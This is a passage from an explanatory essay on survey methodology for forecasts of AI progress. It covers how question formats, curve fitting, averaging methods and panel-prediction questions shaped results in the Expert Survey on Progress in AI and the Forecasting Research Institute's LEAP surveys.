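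The workers also forecast the highest temperature in New York two weeks later, without pay, by spreading probability across 31 bins. About 7% to 9% of those using sliders or text boxes put all their probability in a single bin two degrees wide. They were unlikely to be that certain of the temperature, and probably just wanted to finish. Nobody using Click-and-Drag or the curve put everything in one bin, but about 20% of those using the curve left it as it first appeared. If an organizer had published those answers, readers would have mistaken the form's default for a forecast.

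Crosetto and de Haan had developed Click-and-Drag themselves, and their task, copying a chart against the clock, is not much like forecasting. They also didn't test the Distribution Builder, so their results don't show which of the two tools is better. A comparison of five methods in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys* favored another method, proposed by the economist Charles Manski. The choice of method also matters outside the laboratory. In a survey of Americans about inflation, described in *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, ordinary bins and a single curve set by two sliders gave significantly different results.

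### Five percent or one in 15 million

Forms that ask for percentages are awkward for very unlikely events, because few people think of typing 0.0001%. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which members of the public estimated the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* recounts that the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they completed the phrase "1 in X".

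The low figure came from a follow-up survey of the same sample. Besides changing the scale, the follow-up gave people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. We therefore can't separate the effect of the scale from that of the examples. Even without examples, people who merely think extinction is very unlikely might write a small whole number on a percentage scale and a very large X on a "1 in X" scale. Or the examples may explain most of the difference, since the median answer was close to the probability in the president example. Some people may also have changed their minds when they considered the question again.

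Randomly assigning people to four versions of the question, showing each scale with and without examples, would settle much of this. A further test could replace the rarest examples with more common ones. If the median answer then moved from one in millions to one in thousands, it would be mainly a product of the list of examples. Neither published figure is necessarily closer to what people believed, and many may have believed nothing more definite than "very unlikely".

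*A major flaw* presented the gap as proof that the wording of a question can greatly bias the answers. An author of the institute's report on its AI panel disagreed in a reply, noting that such posts are not official positions of the institute. The reply argued that framing is mainly about how a question is phrased, whereas the extinction result reflects a problem with measuring low probabilities. The distinction is reasonable. The two medians are only five percentage points apart, about as much as filling in bins changed people's confidence in their basketball forecasts. The ratio between them is enormous only because one is so close to zero, and a median near 40% could never rise by a factor of 750,000. But a measurement problem is no less serious here, because people who plan for disasters need to know whether a risk is one in 20 or one in millions.

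Another employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the team was surprised by the size of the effect in the public survey. The employee expected a smaller effect among the experts and superforecasters in the institute's own tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to using probabilities. This is plausible, but it is only a prediction.

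Displayed values may also influence people when the question doesn't ask for a tiny probability. *A major flaw* mainly criticizes a question that offered the AI panel three scenarios for 2030, because even the one labeled slow involved a lot of progress. The critic worries that this makes rapid progress seem more normal. The report's author replied that people could choose the slow scenario as the best match even if they expected less progress than it described, and that the panel includes tests of framing. To measure the effect on this question, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a version whose slowest scenario involves less progress.

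### Questions about a benchmark score or a date

The best-supported result is that people name ranges that are too narrow. Two research teams found this in separate experiments, and even Hu and Simmons, who doubt that bins cure overconfidence, usually got wider ranges when they used bins. A question about a benchmark should therefore ask Ruth for the chance of a score above 60 or above 80 rather than for a 90% range. Similarly, a question about a date should ask how likely the event is by 2030 or 2040, rather than which range of years she is 90% sure will contain it. Surveys of AI researchers have used both types of question. Because the chosen scores or years can influence the answers, an organizer would learn more by varying them between people.

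Only one team has found that bins make people surer of their first guess, though the effect appeared in most of its studies. Nobody has shown that it applies to experts. An organizer who mainly needs the chance that a score will land near the expected value can avoid the problem by asking for that chance before showing any bins. Also asking forecasters which outcomes are possible at all would help readers interpret small probabilities in the tails.

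Evidence on bin order is newer, but it includes a direct test of the cause. Reversing the scale for half the experts would show whether order affects a particular forecast, and averaging the two halves' forecasts would cancel part of the effect. Varying where the bins begin and end would similarly test for partition dependence and partly cancel it. With a small panel, each half may be too small to detect anything but a large effect.

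The gap between 5% and one in 15 million is by far the largest relative effect, but it comes from one survey that changed two things at once, so it doesn't justify dividing experts' small probabilities by 750,000. It does mean that a 2% chance of a sudden jump on a benchmark could partly reflect the percentage scale, especially if the expert has never thought about such a jump before. For benchmarks, at least, outcomes can eventually help show whether such probabilities were too high or too low. Experts who had said one in a million would look wrong after the first jump. If 60 unrelated jumps each had a 5% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened, so seeing none would be strong evidence that 5% was too high.

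## Surveys that ask AI researchers one question in two ways

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI tests question formats on people who work on AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. A fourth round followed in 2024, and the headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up that round's forecasts as "sooner than we thought." The 2023 round is especially useful for studying formats because its raw answers are public and an outsider has reanalyzed them.

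For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of those they reached, 15% took part. They offered everyone $50, regardless of their answers. Half the respondents, chosen at random, got *fixed-years* questions, which ask how likely a milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got *fixed-probabilities* questions, which ask how many years it will be until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person saw only one format throughout the survey, to limit confusion.

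Researchers who reply to such a survey may differ from those who don't, but that can't explain a difference between two random halves of the people who replied. Skipped questions can't explain much either, since on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

### Two readings of one curve

The two formats should give matching answers, as with the two questions about Ruth's benchmark score. A researcher gives the probability that an event will happen by each of three dates in the fixed-years format, and the date by which the event reaches each of three probabilities in the fixed-probabilities format. In both formats, each answer is a point on her CDF.

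The median answers to the two formats should also agree in a large group. If half the researchers think the chance will reach 50% within 20 years, they must also give the milestone at least a 50% chance of arriving by then. The median answer to "How likely is it within 20 years?" should therefore be at least 50%, which can be checked without fitting a curve.

The survey's two broadest milestones both describe machines that outperform people at everything. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median raw answers for each.

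| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

(The last HLMI period is 40 years because of a slip in the 2016 survey, which the organizers kept so that they could compare rounds.)

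Researchers gave inconsistent forecasts for HLMI depending on the question format. Those asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 20 years, but those asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%. With fixed years, the median answer reached 10% after 10 years instead of 5, and 50% after 40 years instead of 20, so the wait was twice as long at both levels. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting and averaging curves, with a 50% chance after 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 in the other.

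The FAOL answers hardly conflict, although they look even further apart, with a 50% chance after 70 years in one format and 10% after 50 years in the other. A single curve could reach 2% after 20 years, 10% after 40 or 50, 50% after 70 and 90% after 100. The only level that both formats recorded directly is 10%, which the median forecast reached after 40 years in the first format and 50 in the second.

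The gap is much clearer for retail salespeople. Half the fixed-years group put the chance that machines would be able to do the job by 2043 at 50% or less. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% thought it would take until 2043 or later for the chance to reach 50%. The median fixed-years answer for 2073 was 90%, but more than 85% of the other group expected the chance to reach that level much earlier.

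Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the fixed-years format gave systematically later dates than the fixed-probabilities format in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their combined forecast gives the two formats equal weight. In 2023 it put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047. Fixed probabilities alone would have given 2040, and fixed years alone 2057.

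Comparisons between rounds are safer because the organizers kept the mix of formats the same. In 2022, the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. In 2023, even the format that produced later dates put it 34 years away, so the move toward earlier dates doesn't depend on which format one trusts.

### Possible reasons for the later dates

The main difference between the two formats seems to be a shift in the whole curve. The laboratory finding that people name ranges that are too narrow doesn't seem to explain it. A fixed-probabilities question in effect asks for an 80% range of dates, and a range that is too narrow should start too late as well as end too early. But the researchers who named dates put a 10% chance of HLMI at 5 years, earlier than the other group. In both formats, the wait for a 50% chance was also four times the wait for a 10% chance, so the forecasts have the same proportions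 up to the median. People often answer in round numbers, so this match may be partly luck.

A pull toward 50%, which some of the experiments found, doesn't explain the difference either. If researchers thought HLMI had a 50% chance within 20 years, the pull would have left their answers at 50% instead of lowering them to 30%.

Perhaps researchers took the years in the question as a hint about when the milestone was likely. For retail salespeople, that might have moved answers later, since many in the other group expected the change well within 20 years. For HLMI, the hint should have had little effect, because the listed years cover roughly the same period as the other group's dates. For FAOL, it should have made forecasts earlier, since the median researcher in the other group didn't reach even a 10% chance for 40 years, but the fixed-years answers were, if anything, slightly later.

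Some respondents may have read "within 10 years," "within 20 years" and "within 50 years" as three separate periods. They would then have split their probability among the periods and seemed to expect the milestone later than they did. In a sign of such confusion, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as time went on, which is impossible if each period includes the one before. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but other misreadings could have gone undetected because the numbers happened to rise. Still, the typical respondent can't have made this mistake about retail salespeople, since the median answers of 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073 add up to far more than 100%.

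The formats may also lead researchers to think about different things. A researcher has to imagine the milestone arriving to name a date, but when asked about the next 20 years, she can start from a world in which it hasn't happened and think about the obstacles. That would fit the results for HLMI and retail salespeople, but the survey offers no way to test it.

### Would a good score settle it?

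Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate. The 2016 answers are the oldest and so the easiest to compare with events, but on the broadest milestones they can barely be tested yet. The combined 2016 forecast gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that it didn't is almost no evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

The survey's narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay, should be more informative, provided people agree on whether AI can do them. The organizers kept asking about every task from 2016, even if they thought AI had already done it. For 15 of the 18 tasks they compared, the 2022 and 2023 forecasts were later than those from 2016. This could mean that the 2016 researchers were too optimistic, or that later respondents read the tasks more strictly.

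Even a clean set of outcomes would mostly show whether researchers had expected AI to progress too quickly or too slowly. When AI progresses faster than they expect, as it did on FrontierMath, the format that produces earlier dates will score better, even if it misstates their beliefs. The fixed-years format will score better if progress is slower than they expect.

### Every task or every occupation

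The choice between HLMI and FAOL makes a much larger difference. Random subsets of respondents answered each question, and Grace and colleagues combined the answers as follows.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

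In 2023 the gap was 69 years at the 50% level, and the raw medians show a large gap in both formats.

The forecasts also put the two milestones in a strange order, with FAOL after HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive sooner, since some human tasks belong to no occupation and the FAOL definition requires only that the machines *could* be built. Adamczewski therefore regards the questions as two framings of one question. Grace and colleagues lean the same way but call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. For example, someone might think that a surgeon's job involves more than a list of separate tasks.

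The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption," and the FAOL question didn't. Researchers who feared a war or an economic collapse could therefore have given later dates for FAOL without contradicting themselves. But this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the milestones were the same and any disruption ruled them out, researchers would have to put the chance of a disruption within 20 years at about 65% to account for the whole difference. If the milestone could still arrive after a disruption, that figure would have to be higher.

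The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. They had therefore just been thinking about the hardest cases when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI group wasn't asked about occupations first and may have pictured more ordinary tasks. Asking a random half of the FAOL group the FAOL question first would show how much the order contributes.

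Respondents may also have misunderstood what FAOL meant. The definitions of both milestones included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Yet Grace and colleagues suspect that some people took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. They base this on tests in which people talked aloud about what they thought the questions meant, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and a researcher who answered the whole survey in about 16 minutes could easily have read it the same way. Her late date might then accurately state what she believed about adoption, and the distortion would come from reading it as a forecast of capability.

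Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same average pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the researchers' direct forecast for HLMI (24 years) than to their direct forecast for FAOL (93 years). This supports the HLMI date only weakly, because progress can speed up or slow down, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

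### Three points and a two-parameter curve

None of the respondents drew a curve. Each gave three points, and the organizers turned them into a full distribution by fitting a *gamma curve*. This is a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. Its density at time t is proportional to

t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ),

where k sets the shape and θ stretches or shrinks the time axis. The organizers then averaged everyone's CDFs at each year. The published 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which is usually not the date that the median respondent would give.

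Analysts can hardly avoid fitting curves of probability over time to the answers. One format produces dates and the other produces probabilities, so analysts must convert both to the same form before combining them. They also need curves to compare survey rounds, because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each round.

But a curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points, though it sometimes comes close. The median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% just under 53 years. The fit is much worse for someone who thinks a milestone will arrive either quite soon or very late. Suppose a researcher puts a 10% chance at 20 years, 50% at 25 and 90% at 150. A gamma curve that matches her answers at 20 and 25 years rises so steeply that it gives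 almost 100% at 150 years. One that matches her answers at 25 and 150 years gives about 45% at 20 years, instead of 10%.

The organizers chose the curve with the smallest total squared error in probability. Turning 90% into 100% adds only 0.01 to that error, while turning 10% into 45% adds about 0.12. The fitted curve therefore stays close to the points at 20 and 25 years and misses the one at 150. Adamczewski noticed this pattern in the survey data. When the gamma curve couldn't match all three points, it often matched two almost perfectly and missed the 10% or 90% point, but never the 50% point. This happens because a fitted probability can't exceed 100%, so overshooting a 90% point adds at most 0.01 to the error, while a miss at 50% can add up to 0.25.

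In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This raised the odds of reaching the milestone in that time from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777. Adamczewski estimates that the squared-error method produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents.

Adamczewski recommends choosing the curve by log loss instead. Log loss is the expected log score with its sign reversed, where the respondent's probability is the belief and the curve's probability is the report. Squared error penalizes a fit that turns 90% into 99.98% no more than one that turns 50% into 60%. Under log loss, the penalty for the first miss is about 26 times the penalty for the second. Changing the loss function avoids the most extreme errors, but a gamma curve still can't match all three points, so Adamczewski also used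 flexible curves that pass through every point a respondent gave. He developed these curves himself and has published the fitted versions, but the full method is proprietary.

### Why the average hardly moved

The combined forecast barely changed after all these repairs. Flexible curves had little more effect than the switch to log loss, and other standard families, such as the Weibull, gave similar results. A mismatch between the curve and a person's beliefs can badly distort that person's forecast, as it did for Karim on the form that accepted only normal curves, but make little difference to the result of a large survey.

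Part of the reason is that averaging CDFs adds up errors in percentage points, not in odds. Changing 90% to 99.98% multiplies the odds by 777 but adds only ten points. If 15% of respondents had an error of that size at the same date and in the same direction, the average would move by 1.5 points. In practice, respondents gave different dates, and the errors partly cancelled, because losing a 90% point can push the average up while losing a 10% point can push it down.

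The errors can be larger between the points a respondent gave than at those points. For the researcher who answered 20, 25 and 150 years, the gamma curve is near 100% at 50 years, while any curve through all three points must be between 50% and 90% there. But most respondents' answers fit the gamma shape better than hers did. Adamczewski says he still doesn't fully understand why the combined effect was so small.

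The distortion would matter more in the early tail. Suppose the average chance of HLMI within a few years is 5%, and 15% of respondents gave 10% for that date. If the fitted curves reduced those 10% answers to nearly zero, the average would fall to about 3.5%, losing almost a third of the probability that matters most to someone planning for an early arrival. Errors would also be less likely to cancel out in a small panel, or in one whose members all expect either a quick breakthrough or a long delay.

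The effect of an error also depends on how forecasts are averaged. Some forecasters recommend the *geometric mean of odds*, which averages the logarithms of people's odds. With this method, a single 777-fold error among ten respondents would nearly double the combined odds. Such an error would also distort the scores of individual respondents. If the milestone took longer than 150 years, the respondent who had said 90% would get a log score of −2.3, but the fitted curve would get −8.5.

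The choice of curve also matters more when the curve extends beyond the respondent's answers. The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Through the last two points, a gamma curve reaches 50% after about 160 years, a Weibull curve after about 140, and a lognormal curve, which is a normal curve on a logarithmic time axis, after about 230. All three give roughly 0.5% at 10 years, so the answers don't favor any of them. A date for a 50% chance of FAOL based only on these answers would therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve. The combined forecast of 2116 depends on it less because it also uses the dates that other researchers named directly.

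### Means, medians and the headline date

Two other choices in Adamczewski's reanalysis changed the result much more. He took the median of the respondents' CDFs at each year instead of the mean, and he pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
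| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His version of the original FAOL analysis gives 2110 for a 50% chance, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Using the same survey, one analyst can report a 50% chance by 2047 and another a 20% chance by 2048.

Pooling explains why the 50% date lies between those for HLMI and FAOL, but not why the 80% date is earlier than both. By 2110 the mean curve reaches 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so pooling them with a mean would give 65%. Since the flexible curves have little effect, most of the difference must come from using the median.

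A median leaves out much of the disagreement between people. If five experts are each certain of a different arrival year (2030, 2040, 2060, 2100 and 2300), the mean of their CDFs reaches 20% in 2030 and 80% in 2100, which reflects how far apart they are. The median jumps from 0% to 100% in 2060, the third expert's date, so the group looks certain of a year that four of its members reject. The researchers in the survey were less certain than these five, but the median of their forecasts also gave a lower chance than the mean for early years and a higher one for late years.

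An analyst can take the median probability at each year or the median year at each probability and get the same curve. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't looked for a proof. One follows from the reasoning that links the two question formats. A researcher gives at least 50% by 2060 exactly when her 50% date is 2060 or earlier, so a majority for one statement is a majority for the other, and the same holds for any year and probability. This works for an odd number of people with steadily rising curves. With an even number, averaging the middle two answers can produce slightly different results. Means don't have this property. The average FAOL date for a 90% chance was about a million years away because the organizers entered answers such as "never" as 100 million years, though at most about one respondent in a hundred can have given such an answer.

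Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean, which he calls a reasonable choice. The geometric mean of odds wasn't practical because so many of the curves reach 0% or 100%, and he could apply it only after moving extreme probabilities to a chosen limit. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, it gave about the same curve as the ordinary mean. It therefore makes little difference to the ordinary mean whether a researcher gives HLMI a 10% or a 0.1% chance by some date.

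No single curve describes the FAOL answers well. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of researchers who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near 100%. The median can swing from one group to the other when a few people change their minds, while the mean falls in a range that few researchers chose. He therefore recommends showing how widely the answers vary. In the pooled data, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The published charts showed a much narrower 95% confidence interval, which measures how precisely the survey estimated the mean, not how much researchers disagreed.

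If some respondents took FAOL to mean adoption, pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers mixes forecasts of two different events. Adamczewski replies that the organizers already combine fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, although those disagree too. But those formats ask about the same event by construction, while HLMI and FAOL may not. His stronger argument is that readers will choose a headline date if analysts don't. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, from the organizers at AI Impacts, led with the HLMI date and acknowledged that leaving out FAOL made the summary biased. Adamczewski also looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for either milestone, six of them only for HLMI and one for both.

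## Asking experts to predict what a panel will say

A scoring rule needs an outcome, but nobody measures whether AI progress in a given year was "slow" or "rapid". An organizer can instead ask forecasters to predict how a panel will later judge it. The panel's verdict is a number, such as the share of panelists who choose "rapid", so the organizer can score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, a forecaster does best to report the share she expects on average.

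The payment rewards the expert for predicting what the judges will say. Her answer may also show what she believes about AI, depending on how she expects the judges to behave.

### Predicting another team's forecast

The idea also works when nobody will be able to judge the outcome later. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and her prize shrinks with the squared distance between her prediction and that median. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend the method for questions about existential risk, where nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting the worst outcome.

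Rewarding experts for agreeing can also reward them for putting in little effort. In one of Karger and colleagues' examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same number, the other two can win only by doing it too.

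Honesty is also harder to sustain when forecasters share some information. Suppose a published trend suggests a benchmark score of 30, while Ruth's private evidence suggests 60. She trusts both equally, so she believes 45. Each member of the other team also has private evidence and weighs it equally with the trend. Ruth expects that evidence to average 45, so if they report honestly, she should expect their median to be about 37.5 and report that to win the prize. If everyone reasons this way and cares only about the prize, the reports keep moving until everyone says 30. If everyone cares equally about matching the other team and being right, Ruth reports 40.

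Karger and colleagues prove that honesty is the best reply in a model without a shared starting point, where each forecaster has only her own unbiased evidence. They recognize that people may hold back private information and recommend large teams that discuss what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. For an unpublished training method, each person's chance of finding it might be closer to 0.1%, and the chance that they all miss it would then be 95%.

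The method did well in an experiment with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One randomly assigned group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The organizers drew the third group's winners by lot. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. However, Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the participants predicting the panel had reason to think its members were better forecasters than themselves. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other might behave differently.

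A second measure of accuracy, which used five quantiles from each forecast, slightly favored the group paid for accuracy. But it added up the squared distances between the five quantiles and the outcome, so a forecaster would do best by entering her mean five times. This measure therefore can't show whether reciprocal scoring leads people to report honestly how uncertain they are.

### The Bayesian truth serum

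The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person two questions: what is your own answer, and what share of people will give each answer? The second earns a log score against the actual shares. The first earns

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore pays well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

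This rewards honesty because people's own opinions tell them something about other people's. Suppose a large panel has to say whether AI progress has been rapid. Everyone starts out believing that the share of panelists who see it as rapid is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. Someone who sees it as rapid takes this as evidence for the higher figure and expects a share of 50%. Someone who disagrees expects 33%. The average prediction will lie between 33% and 50%, so each side expects its own answer to be more common than predicted. A panelist who sees rapid progress has an expected score of 0.11 for saying so and −0.19 for denying it. A panelist who disagrees has an expected score of 0.05 for an honest answer and −0.28 for a dishonest one.

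The result requires a large panel, a question with a fixed list of answers, and people who start from the same beliefs and expect everyone else to be honest. Lehmann notes that starting beliefs often differ a lot, and that a group can earn at least as much by coordinating on dishonest answers. Most experiments on the method simply told participants that honesty would pay, without explaining the formula. Their answers became more honest, but this is mainly evidence that they believed the statement.

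### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a question similar to the second of Prelec's. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of its panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each one as the best match for the general level of progress. Unlike the other team in reciprocal scoring, these panelists will have seen what happened. Forecasters who are still on the panel could vote to make their own predictions come true, but with 339 experts, one vote would change a scenario's share by only 0.3 percentage points.

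The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. Two experts with very different beliefs can both answer 23%.

| Expert | Belief about 2030 | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress; the vote will be unanimous either way | 23% | 23% |
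| Karim | Progress will certainly be moderate, and 23% of panelists will call it rapid | 23% | 0% |

More generally, if an expert gives rapid progress a probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b if it doesn't, her expected share is

pa + (1 − p)b.

This equals p when the panel is sure to be unanimous and correct, or when the two kinds of error cancel. They don't usually cancel for an unlikely event, because the panel has many more chances to see it wrongly than to miss it. Someone who gives rapid progress a 5% chance and expects a tenth of the panel to be wrong whether or not it happens should answer 14%. Solving the formula for p shows that the published figure reveals little about it.

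| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The expected share of panelists who will choose "rapid" equals the chance that a panelist picked at random will choose it. But few readers would take "a 23% chance of rapid progress" to mean that. Checking the totals wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since shares and probabilities both add up to 100%.

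### The criticism and the correction

Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in an addition to *A major flaw*, which also criticized LEAP's choice of scenarios. If asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted, even someone who thinks an eruption is about as likely as not should answer close to 0% or 100%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

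In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal found that the institute had mixed up three quantities. The survey asked for the share of panelists who would choose each scenario, a footnote described the chance that panelists would choose a scenario, and the main text gave the chance of the scenario itself. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance but expects the panel to make some mistakes, so the chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice is 36%. The expert's best answer to the survey question is 35% if the scoring rule penalizes squared error, as LEAP's does, and 20% if it penalizes absolute error.

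Respondents probably mixed up these quantities too. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster who took part admitted to reading it as the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. So the 23% may be an average of answers to different questions.

Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities. He compared the question to reciprocal scoring and said predicting a verdict had allowed the institute to reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, who worked on both projects, also argued to titotal that even if a stubborn panelist, Bob, will call progress rapid whatever happens, his forecast of his peers' answers is still useful and researchers can score it. Titotal replied that researchers can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel using one number.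 Someone who expects a 50% vote for "rapid" might think rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panel will vote at random.

Karger is right that a question about the panel's verdict can be scored, while a direct question about "rapid progress" can't be until somebody decides what counts. But that is a reason to ask experts for both their own belief and their prediction of the verdict. This is close to titotal's recommendation to ask first for the chance of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and perhaps for the share of the panel who would agree if progress really were rapid.

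The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how respondents interpreted the question.

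### When the slowest option includes a lot of progress

Bouchard's original objection, that the scenarios could make rapid progress seem normal, would apply even if the survey had asked for probabilities. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a three-minute song as good as one from a major label, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this too much progress for a minimum. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard cited as evidence a Metaculus forecast that put a reliable household robot in mid-2032, although some of that question's conditions were stricter.

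As Murphy replied, the three options cover every outcome because respondents only had to predict which scenario would match *best*. But an answer of "slow" could mean either stagnation or a world with dishwasher robots. The first version of the report also omitted "best matching" from the results, which Murphy quickly agreed to fix.

The options could still affect the answers. As with the bins on a form, people may lean toward an even spread. That would give "rapid" a third of the total with three options, but a quarter if the form added a fourth for stagnation. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that a strong effect was unlikely because respondents hadn't treated the slow scenario as a very high bar and LEAP's other questions allowed much lower forecasts. Bouchard replied that almost any result could be explained this way, though a mismatch with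 the other questions would at least have been a warning sign.

People also disagree about what the scenarios mean. Bouchard saw the slow scenario as nearly human-level AI, the institute summarized it as a plateau close to current abilities, and some panelists told Murphy that AI had already reached it. Each scenario combines research, software, art, driving and robotics, which may advance at different speeds. By 2030, AI could match the rapid scenario in mathematics and the slow one in housework. Even if panelists agreed on every fact, their votes would then split because they weighted mathematics and housework differently.

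### What changed in 2026

Murphy said in November 2025 that the institute would share results from LEAP's framing tests, but the highlights it published from the April and May 2026 survey don't include any.

The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios with more guidance. It told respondents to consider both how capable AI would be and how much experts might disagree about a given level of capability. It also showed them the average answers from LEAP's 2025 survey, including about 22% for "rapid", which may have influenced their forecasts. The instructions suit a prediction of a panel's verdict, but the paper calls the answers each respondent's "subjective probability" that the world will end up in a scenario. The median expert gave "rapid" 10%. When LEAP's own experts took a shorter version in February 2026, their median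 was 20%, but the two groups had different mixes of experts and answered at different times.

LEAP also began asking respondents to predict its own panel's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and said when this would happen if it did. The first answer is a true probability because the panel will either reach that majority by then or not, but panelists might recognize such AI years after it appears, or before it fully meets the definition.

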